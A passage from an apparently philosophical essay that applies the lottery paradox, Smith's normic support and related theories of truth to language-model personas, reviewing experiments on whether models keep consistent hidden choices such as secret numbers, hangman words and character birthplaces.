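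Smith ranks possible situations by how normal they are, and a situation is less normal the more explanation it needs. Evidence E gives a claim A what he calls normic support if the most normal situations where E is true and A is false are less normal than the most normal ones where both are true. He proposes that a belief is justified only if it has normic support. For a persona, we can treat the prompt as the evidence and the most normal completions as the core.

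An event can be normal without being frequent. Suppose Tim would get home by six if there were no roadworks, but roadworks delay him every day. Smith thinks there is a sense in which Tim still normally gets home by six, because each late arrival has an explanation and an arrival at six would need none.

#### The galley and the birthplace

Marta's prompt says she runs a strict galley, which implies that she makes the crew wash their pans. If she lets dirty pans pile up for a week in some completion, a reader will look for a reason. Perhaps she is ill, or the user has told her to relax, or the model has lost the character. So the claim that she makes the crew wash their pans is true on this test.

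Now suppose the model has her say "Gdańsk" in 95% of completions. If she says "Trieste" instead, that needs no explanation, because the prompt doesn't specify her birthplace. It is therefore not true that she was born in Gdańsk, and it wouldn't become true if the figure rose to 99.99%. A studio would probably make the same distinction, reporting the dirty pans as a fault but accepting "Trieste".

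A claim can also be true under this test when its probability is low. Suppose training has made the model so agreeable that Marta lets the crew off in 55% of completions. Like Tim's roadworks, the training explains each lapse, so she still counts as a strict cook, but the model plays her badly.

Normic support is closed under conjunction, and a conjunction has as much support as its least supported part. The minimum rule for degrees of truth works similarly, but Smith's theory avoids that rule's absurd result for the ten towns because none of the ten denials has any support. "Marta was born in one of the ten towns" has support, although no claim that names a town does. Douven and Williamson's theorem doesn't apply to the ranking, because the ranking depends on explanation as well as logic and probability.

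The preface paradox is harder to handle. If the prompt implies each of Marta's fifty traits, it is true that she has all fifty, although only 36% of completions show them all. Smith considers a similar result about health. If we can justifiably believe of each healthy person that they won't soon have a fatal heart attack, closure under conjunction would let us justifiably believe that nobody in an enormous group of healthy people will. He doesn't find this clearly disastrous, but partly because of it he stays neutral on closure in that paper. In the later *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, he argues that we should resolve the lottery paradox by giving up lottery beliefs, not closure.

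The result is easier to accept for a persona than for belief. "Marta has all fifty traits" describes the part as written rather than predicting the next conversation, and a part can include fifty traits even if no performance fully shows all of them.

#### A problem about random sampling

Smith holds that all the outcomes of a random process are equally normal. A run of 100 heads needs no more explanation than any other sequence of 100 tosses, even though it looks remarkable. This seems to undermine the test for personas, because a language model produces every completion by random draws, including the one with the dirty pans. If all completions are equally normal, they all belong in the core, and the test reduces to supertruth.

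Smith faces a similar problem with a digital scale. Small random disturbances could add up to a large error, much as coin tosses could produce a very large number of heads. He replies that a scale has a function, and when its reading is far from the true weight, something has interfered with that function, even if the interference was random. Coins have no function that they fail to perform by landing heads. A persona seems more like the scale, because the prompt gives the model a part to play. A week of dirty pans is a failure to play that part, but no choice of birthplace is.

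But Smith admits that this reply is fragile. If we know that some outcome of a random process would have badly disrupted the reading, we can justifiably believe only that the reading is probably close to the true weight, even if we don't know which outcome would have disrupted it. Anyone who understands sampling has this kind of information about Marta, because they know that some draws would take her out of character. So they should not believe outright that she will make the crew wash their pans in the next conversation.

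This limits what we can predict, but it need not change what is true of Marta as the prompt specifies her, since random draws don't alter what the role requires. The drawback is that we can no longer use truths about her to predict much of what the model will do. An engineer can't discover those truths by counting completions, and has to read the prompt and decide what it implies. People will sometimes disagree about that, for example whether a strict cook shouts.

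Philosophers also disagree about the theory as an account of belief. McGlynn, in *Justification as 'would-be' knowledge*, argues against it and defends the traditional view that high enough likelihood is sufficient for justification, including in lottery cases. Ochoa Echeverria's thesis compares the main non-probabilistic conditions and finds that only Smith's is suitable for explaining why we don't know that a lottery ticket will lose. It also argues that closure is incorrect, so accepting Smith's condition doesn't require accepting closure.

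### The tests side by side

The table compares a threshold of 0.9 with the four alternatives on the same claims. We assume that the sampler cuts nothing off, use the smallest stable set, and follow Holguín's account of the best guess. We sort birthplaces by town unless a row is marked otherwise, and we sort other claims into yes and no. In every row but the last, Marta comes from one of the six Portuguese towns.

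| Claim | Probability | Threshold 0.9 | Supertruth | Stability | Best guess | Normality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta is a cook | 0.999 | True | Not true | True | True | True |
| She makes the crew wash their pans (agreeable model) | 0.45 | Not true | Not true | Not true | Not true | True |
| She was born in one of the six towns | 1 | True | True | True | True | True |
| She was born in Lisbon | 0.56 | Not true | Not true | True | True | Not true |
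| She was born in Lisbon (parishes listed separately) | 0.56 | Not true | Not true | Not true | Not true | Not true |
| She was not born in Coimbra | 0.97 | True | Not true | True | True | Not true |
| She was not born in Gdańsk (ten equally likely towns) | 0.9 | True | Not true | Not true | Not true | Not true |

Supertruth and stability still use a threshold but change its value. Supertruth raises it to 1, and a sampler with a cut-off adds another threshold for each token. Under stability, the threshold depends on the probabilities and how we group the answers. Holguín uses no threshold because only the order of the answers matters to him, but that order can change when we group the answers differently. For example, if Lisbon's parishes are listed separately, the best guess is Porto, at 0.18. Jovićević's factor and Goodman and Salow's threshold bring a fixed number back into the question-relative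 approach.

Smith's test also uses no threshold. A claim that the prompt implies stays true however improbable it becomes, as long as it still holds in some completions. For example, Marta's prompt implies that she makes the crew wash their pans, but in most of the agreeable model's completions she lets them leave the pans dirty. Smith's test makes it true that she makes them wash up, while stability and the best guess both make it true that she lets them leave the pans dirty.

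## Whether answers from separate conversations describe one persona

Most of the responses so far take the probabilities of all claims about Marta from one distribution over completions. But people who study a persona often ask each question in a fresh conversation, and the resulting probabilities may not fit any single distribution. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers ask models about a secret choice the models never made.

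### Adding up the yes answers

Huang and colleagues gave 17 models a context in which a user asks the model to think of a secret whole number from 1 to 10 and the model replies that it has. The researchers, not the models, wrote this reply. They then asked in 200 separate runs whether the number was 1, and did the same for each number from 2 to 10. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and did not cut off unlikely tokens.

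If each run really contains a hidden number and the model answers truthfully, the ten rates of "yes" must add up to 1.

1. Let qᵢ be the probability that the hidden number is i. In the runs that ask "is it i?", the model says yes exactly when the number is i, so the rate of "yes" is qᵢ.
2. The model fixes its number before the question arrives, so the question cannot affect it. The ten probabilities therefore describe the same choice, although they come from different batches of runs.
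3. In every run the number takes exactly one of the ten values, so q₁ + q₂ + … + q₁₀ = 1.

It makes no difference whether the model has favourite numbers or picks a new one each time.

Seven of the 17 models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, never said yes, so their rates summed to 0. The rates summed to 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.195 for the largest LLaMA 3.1 model. (The paper also lists −0.005 for o1-mini, which must be an error, since a sum of frequencies cannot be negative.) The sum for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 1.085, close enough to 1 for sampling error to explain the difference, but that model did much worse when the researchers changed how many numbers it could choose from.

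| Numbers to choose from | GPT-4o's average "yes" rate per number | Sum of the rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 73% | 2.18 |
| 5 | 32% | 1.6 |
| 7 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 2.03 |
| 10 | 11% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0% | 0 |

If the model had a number in mind, the sum would be about 1 in every row, so the sum close to 1 for ten numbers looks like a coincidence.

The row for two numbers is the most damaging to threshold truth. The model denied each number in 100% of the runs where it was asked about that number, even though in the context the number must be 1 or 2. For three claims like these, Dietrich and List's result should guarantee consistency at any threshold above two thirds, but at the observed rates even a threshold of 1 fails. The guarantee depends on the lower limit on a conjunction's probability, which holds only if all the probabilities come from the same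 completions.

A question that got no yes answers in 200 runs could still have a yes rate of up to about 1.5%, and softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. So a threshold of exactly 1, applied to the model's real probabilities, would probably count neither denial as true, while a threshold of 0.98 would almost certainly count both. Rare yes answers can't explain the sums of 0. If the yes rate for number i is qᵢ, the chance of no yes in 200 runs is (1 − qᵢ)²⁰⁰, which is at most e^(−200qᵢ). If the rates summed to 1, the chance of never seeing a yes for any number would be at most e^(−200).

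The results have other limits. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact sums are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment is about numbers, so applying it to a character's birthplace is an analogy. A "no" may also be honest, because if there is no number, the false statement is the one the researchers supplied. The AI company Opper has posted an exchange in which Claude Opus 4.7 says it has picked a number but adds that it carries no hidden state between turns. This is a single anecdote, but the model's addition comes close to withdrawing the claim that there is a number, which would remove the contradiction. It is harder for Marta to withdraw the claim that she has a birthplace, since a person must have been born somewhere.

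### Why likely answers need not fit together

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that even a much better model would give incoherent answers to questions asked separately. Suppose a model's probability of answering yes is 0.4 for "Was Marta born in Gdańsk?", 0.4 for "Was she born in Trieste?" and 0.8 for "Was she born in one of the two?" These probabilities are coherent. But if the software always picks the more likely answer, the answers will be no, no and yes, which is the lottery paradox with a threshold of one half.

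Asking for odds instead doesn't help. In an example of Goldstein's, adapted here to Marta, the model assigns some probability to each of three sets of odds being the correct one.

| Set of odds | Model's probability for it | Gdańsk | Trieste | Either town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent, but the most likely answers to three separate questions are 30%, 40% and 30%, which are not coherent together. The last is 30% because two of the rows give that figure. Someone who traded at these odds would pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if Marta comes from Gdańsk, pay $40 for a similar ticket on Trieste, and sell a ticket on "either town" for $30. The ticket they sold pays out exactly when one of the other two does, so they lose $40 whatever happens. A person who was unsure which of the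 three rows was right would average them, which gives a coherent 21%, 25% and 46%.

The same thing can happen with a persona's tastes. If a model is unsure how Marta ranks fish, stew and soup, its most likely answers to separate questions can be that she prefers fish to stew, stew to soup, and soup to fish.

These examples assume that the software picks the most likely answer. Goldstein points out that sampling makes the problem worse in one way, because the same question can get a yes in one run and a no in the next. But over many runs, the rate of each answer would match the model's probabilities, so if those were coherent, the rates would sum correctly. Huang and colleagues did sample, without a cut-off, so sums of 0 and 2.18 mean that the models' probabilities were themselves incoherent. Goldstein assumes coherent probabilities because he is describing an ideally rational model.

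He also considers a model that gives up such coherence so that its answers agree. It might treat some questions as basic and make its other answers follow from them. If it settled on "no" for nine of Marta's ten towns, it would have to be certain of "yes" for the tenth. Goldstein expects this to make the model worse at predicting text, which it is trained to do. This approach would also repeat the fault in Kyburg's idea of accepting claims in a fixed order, because Marta would come from whichever town the model left until last.

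### Whether there was a choice to report

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested whether telling a model to choose secretly creates a choice. He showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one, keep it secret and reply only "DONE". His software inserted the "DONE" instead of letting the model generate it. When he later asked which option the model had chosen, its answers across runs were spread over all ten. Every run had the same text up to the "DONE" and therefore the same internal state, so no run could have contained a choice that another run lacked.

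He then repeated the game with the choice stated in the context, for example as option 8. The models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. When he asked for the value beside the option instead of its number, both models gave the right value in all 160 cases. He also sampled an option and added it to the conversation, and later answers were consistent with it about 99% of the time.

These results bear on an experiment in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which models played a version of twenty questions with ten possible targets. After each turn, the experimenters copied the conversation into a side branch and asked the model there which target it had selected. When the targets were numbers, GPT-4o's reported target changed in about 43% of turns, although its visible answers never contradicted one another. Luo and colleagues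 treat these reports as a record of the model's internal belief and conclude that a model whose hidden goal keeps shifting lacks the consistency a believable persona needs.

Shkolnikov objects that the side question adds text, so the answer shows only what the model favours after reading it. The conversation also grows between side questions, which can change the answer even if there was no earlier belief. Luo and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, so random draws are not the main cause of the changing answers. When Shkolnikov asked repeatedly about a choice that nobody had made, the answers shifted in a similar way. The shifting almost stopped when the context included a choice. He allows that models may represent a target internally, but thinks that finding such a representation requires evidence from inside the model. So if Marta says "Gdańsk" in one side conversation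 and "Trieste" in a later one, we can't conclude that she changed her mind.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) argues generally that a model that sees only the visible conversation can't be guaranteed to answer correctly about a hidden choice. Suppose the model hosts a game of hangman, and the letters so far fit both "maze" and "gaze". The player guesses G. The correct reply is yes if the secret word is "gaze" and no if it is "maze". The model sees the same text in both cases, so its probability of saying yes is the same, and it can't be guaranteed to reply correctly for both words.

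The argument rules out a secret that varies between runs with the same visible text. It does not rule out a model that plays "maze" every time, because all its replies would fit that one word even while the player was still guessing. Similarly, if a model always plays Marta as a native of Gdańsk, separate runs can all agree. Problems arise when her birthplace varies from run to run, and so does the lottery paradox.

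Threshold truth does not need a hidden choice of birthplace. Suppose Marta says yes to each of the ten towns in exactly 10% of separate runs. The rates then sum to 1 and match how often she names each town, even though no run contains a birthplace until she answers. We should expect this if a persona is a role with many possible continuations. The lack of a hidden choice is therefore not in itself a problem for any response to the paradox, though rates that fit no probability distribution are.

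### Contradictions inside one conversation

Goldstein thinks a single conversation might avoid the incoherence. If Marta has already said that Gdańsk is 30% likely and Trieste 40%, both figures are in the context when the user asks about "either town", and a strong enough model can give the only consistent answer, 70%. He suggests that any coherent beliefs and desires would then belong to the conversation and not to the underlying model.

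Nothing in principle prevents this, but Huang and colleagues found that real models often failed to do it. They told a model to imagine an object, then asked it up to 250 questions comparing that object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant or lighter than a cat. The questions covered volume, length, weight, density and hardness. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and finished only 27 of 200 games (13.5%) without a contradiction, while the smaller GPT-4o mini finished none.

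The missing object explains only part of this. Even when the researchers told GPT-4o the object at each step, it finished 21% to 27.5% of games, depending on the condition. The model also made mistakes in the comparisons, so most of the contradictions would probably have occurred anyway.

Contradictions within a completion are a problem for threshold truth, and their cause matters less. A threshold above one half prevents a claim and its denial from both passing only if no completion makes both true. Suppose that in 95% of very long completions, Marta says early on that she grew up in Gdańsk and later that she never saw the city as a child. Both claims pass a threshold of 0.9, and they contradict each other even if the rule for "and" is not applied.

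We could count only the consistent completions, but for GPT-4o's long games that would discard 86.5% of the data. We could also divide each completion into consistent fragments, as Lewis did with the Holmes stories, and decide separately how to combine them. Either way, the definition of P(A) needs to specify how to treat completions that contradict themselves and how long the completions are, since longer ones have more chances to contradict themselves.

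### Writing the choice down

A model can keep a secret if its software stores the secret as text and includes it in the model's input at each turn. Baldelli and colleagues tested this by splitting games of hangman into branches after four turns. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked about five candidate words, including the revealed one, that all fitted the letters so far. A game counted as consistent if the model confirmed the revealed word and rejected the rest. The table gives the share of consistent games, out of 50 for each entry.

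| What the model could see | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Also all its earlier private reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Also short private notes, rewritten each turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

Some failures resemble the results for hidden numbers. The model rejected every candidate in some games, like the seven models whose rates summed to 0, and confirmed several in others, as GPT-4o did with three numbers. Memory systems that search the earlier conversation did not help, since the secret word was never in it. Baldelli and colleagues also observed the problem in the public chat services of late 2025 running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

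The second task is closer to playing Marta. The model acted as a patient with an undisclosed illness so that a medical student could practise diagnosis. When the four models had only the visible conversation, they were consistent in 2% to 26% of sessions. Private notes raised consistency to 70% for GPT-OSS 20B, 96% for GPT-OSS 120B and 56% for the larger Qwen3. The smaller Qwen3 improved only from 12% to 18%. Without notes, it often told the student what the illness was.

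Models that reason before answering can record a choice in their private reasoning, but chat software usually discards this text after each turn. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports that gpt-oss could carry out a calculation over 196 dependent steps when the software returned its earlier reasoning each time, but failed when the software did not. It still failed when the same reasoning was moved into the visible reply. So whether Marta has a birthplace that lasts from one turn to the next may depend on a software setting that her users can't see.

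Private notes should also correct the sums. If the model writes down a town before the user asks anything, and then answers from its notes, the question can't affect the hidden choice in any run. The proof about hidden numbers then applies, so the rates of "yes" for the ten towns must add up to 1.

### What each response has to change

Without such notes, anyone who proposes a response to the paradox has to explain where its probabilities come from. In the case of the two numbers, for example, "not 1", "not 2" and "one or the other" would all have a probability of about 1, even though they cannot all be true.

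Someone who follows Kyburg gives up the rule that accepting two claims means accepting their conjunction, but still relies on limits to how fast the joint probability can fall as claims are added. Those limits don't apply when the probabilities come from separate runs. Three claims that each seem certain can then contradict one another, and adding up their shortfalls from certainty won't reveal the conflict. A follower of Kyburg therefore has to measure every claim on the same completions. Otherwise even short arguments become unsafe, including the proofs by contradiction that the view was supposed to keep.

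The smallest change is to read the claims as being about what Marta would say if asked, which is exactly what separate runs measure. "The model would say no if asked whether it was 1" and "the model would say no if asked whether it was 2" are both true. But each claim must then include the wording of the question. Marta would say no to each of the ten towns, and we can't conclude anything from that about which town she would name if the question were open.

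Degrees of truth don't help with such figures either. The minimum rule would make the conjunction of the three claims true to degree 1, although the conjunction is a contradiction. Edgington's rule gives the same result, because it guarantees that the conclusion is fully true when all three premises are. Her verities, or degrees of truth, have to come from one measure over one set of completions.

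Speaking only of probabilities is safe if each one is about a particular future answer. A user can be nearly certain that GPT-4o will answer no to 1 and nearly certain that it will answer no to 2, since these are different events in different conversations. It would be a mistake to treat the figures as credences about a single hidden number. With three numbers, someone who used the rates as betting odds would pay $2.18 for tickets that pay $1 each, though only one could win.

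Supertruth, stability and the question-dependent theories replace the threshold with tests that select a core of completions, so they can't be applied until someone supplies complete and consistent completions. Best guesses about "Which town?" and "Gdańsk or not?" should both come from sorting the same completions, not from asking the model each question in a separate run. Smith's normality test depends instead on what the prompt implies, so odd answers in separate runs change our assessment of the model's performance but not what is true of Marta.

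### Comparing joint and separate probabilities

An investigator could find out how much this matters for a given persona by measuring the same claims in both ways. In one set of runs, the investigator asks Marta an open question about where she was born and counts how often she names each town. In the other set, the investigator asks her one yes-or-no question per run, about a single town. If both sets describe the same distribution, the "yes" rate for Gdańsk should equal the share of open answers that name Gdańsk, and the "yes" rates for all the towns she might name should add up to 1.

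A difference in this comparison might come from the change in wording and not from asking the questions separately. A third set of runs, in which each conversation contains all ten yes-or-no questions in random order, would help to tell these apart. The first question in each conversation follows only the original context, so its answer is equivalent to one from a separate run. The investigator can compare how often Marta says yes to Gdańsk when it comes first and when it comes tenth. If she never says yes when it comes first but does in most runs where she has already denied the other nine towns, her earlier answers are making the conversation coherent, and the figures from separate runs do not describe it.

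Shkolnikov's method works well for running the test on models whose inner workings are public. His software saves the model's state at one point in a conversation, restores it for each question, and reads the probabilities of the possible answers directly instead of counting samples. Reading them directly avoids a problem he found in another experiment, in which models answered yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. The sampler's cut-off allowed the false answer in only 123 of 480 states for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those states, about one answer in five was false. A measured rate of zero can therefore result from the sampler rather than the model's scores.

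With a commercial model, the investigator has to estimate rates by counting answers. If Marta says yes to each town 10% of the time, 200 runs per town give the sum of the ten rates a standard error of about 0.07, so a sum of 0.9 would not be clear evidence of a mismatch. A thousand runs per town reduce the error to 0.03. The investigator should also ask some "or" questions, such as whether she was born in Gdańsk or Trieste, because the ten rates can sum to 1 by chance and still not fit the answers about pairs of towns.

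Some evidence suggests that training could improve the results. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson trained small language models from scratch on an artificial language for putting things in order. They devised a way to read off each model's degrees of belief and measured how far these broke the rules of logic and probability. The models were incoherent after training on consistent texts, but gradually became more coherent with further training on texts they had generated. Luo and colleagues tried a more direct method, penalising a 14-billion-parameter model whenever the secret target it reported moved away from its first report. The rate of change fell from 37% to 14% of turns, but the model's visible answers still contradicted one another in every game.
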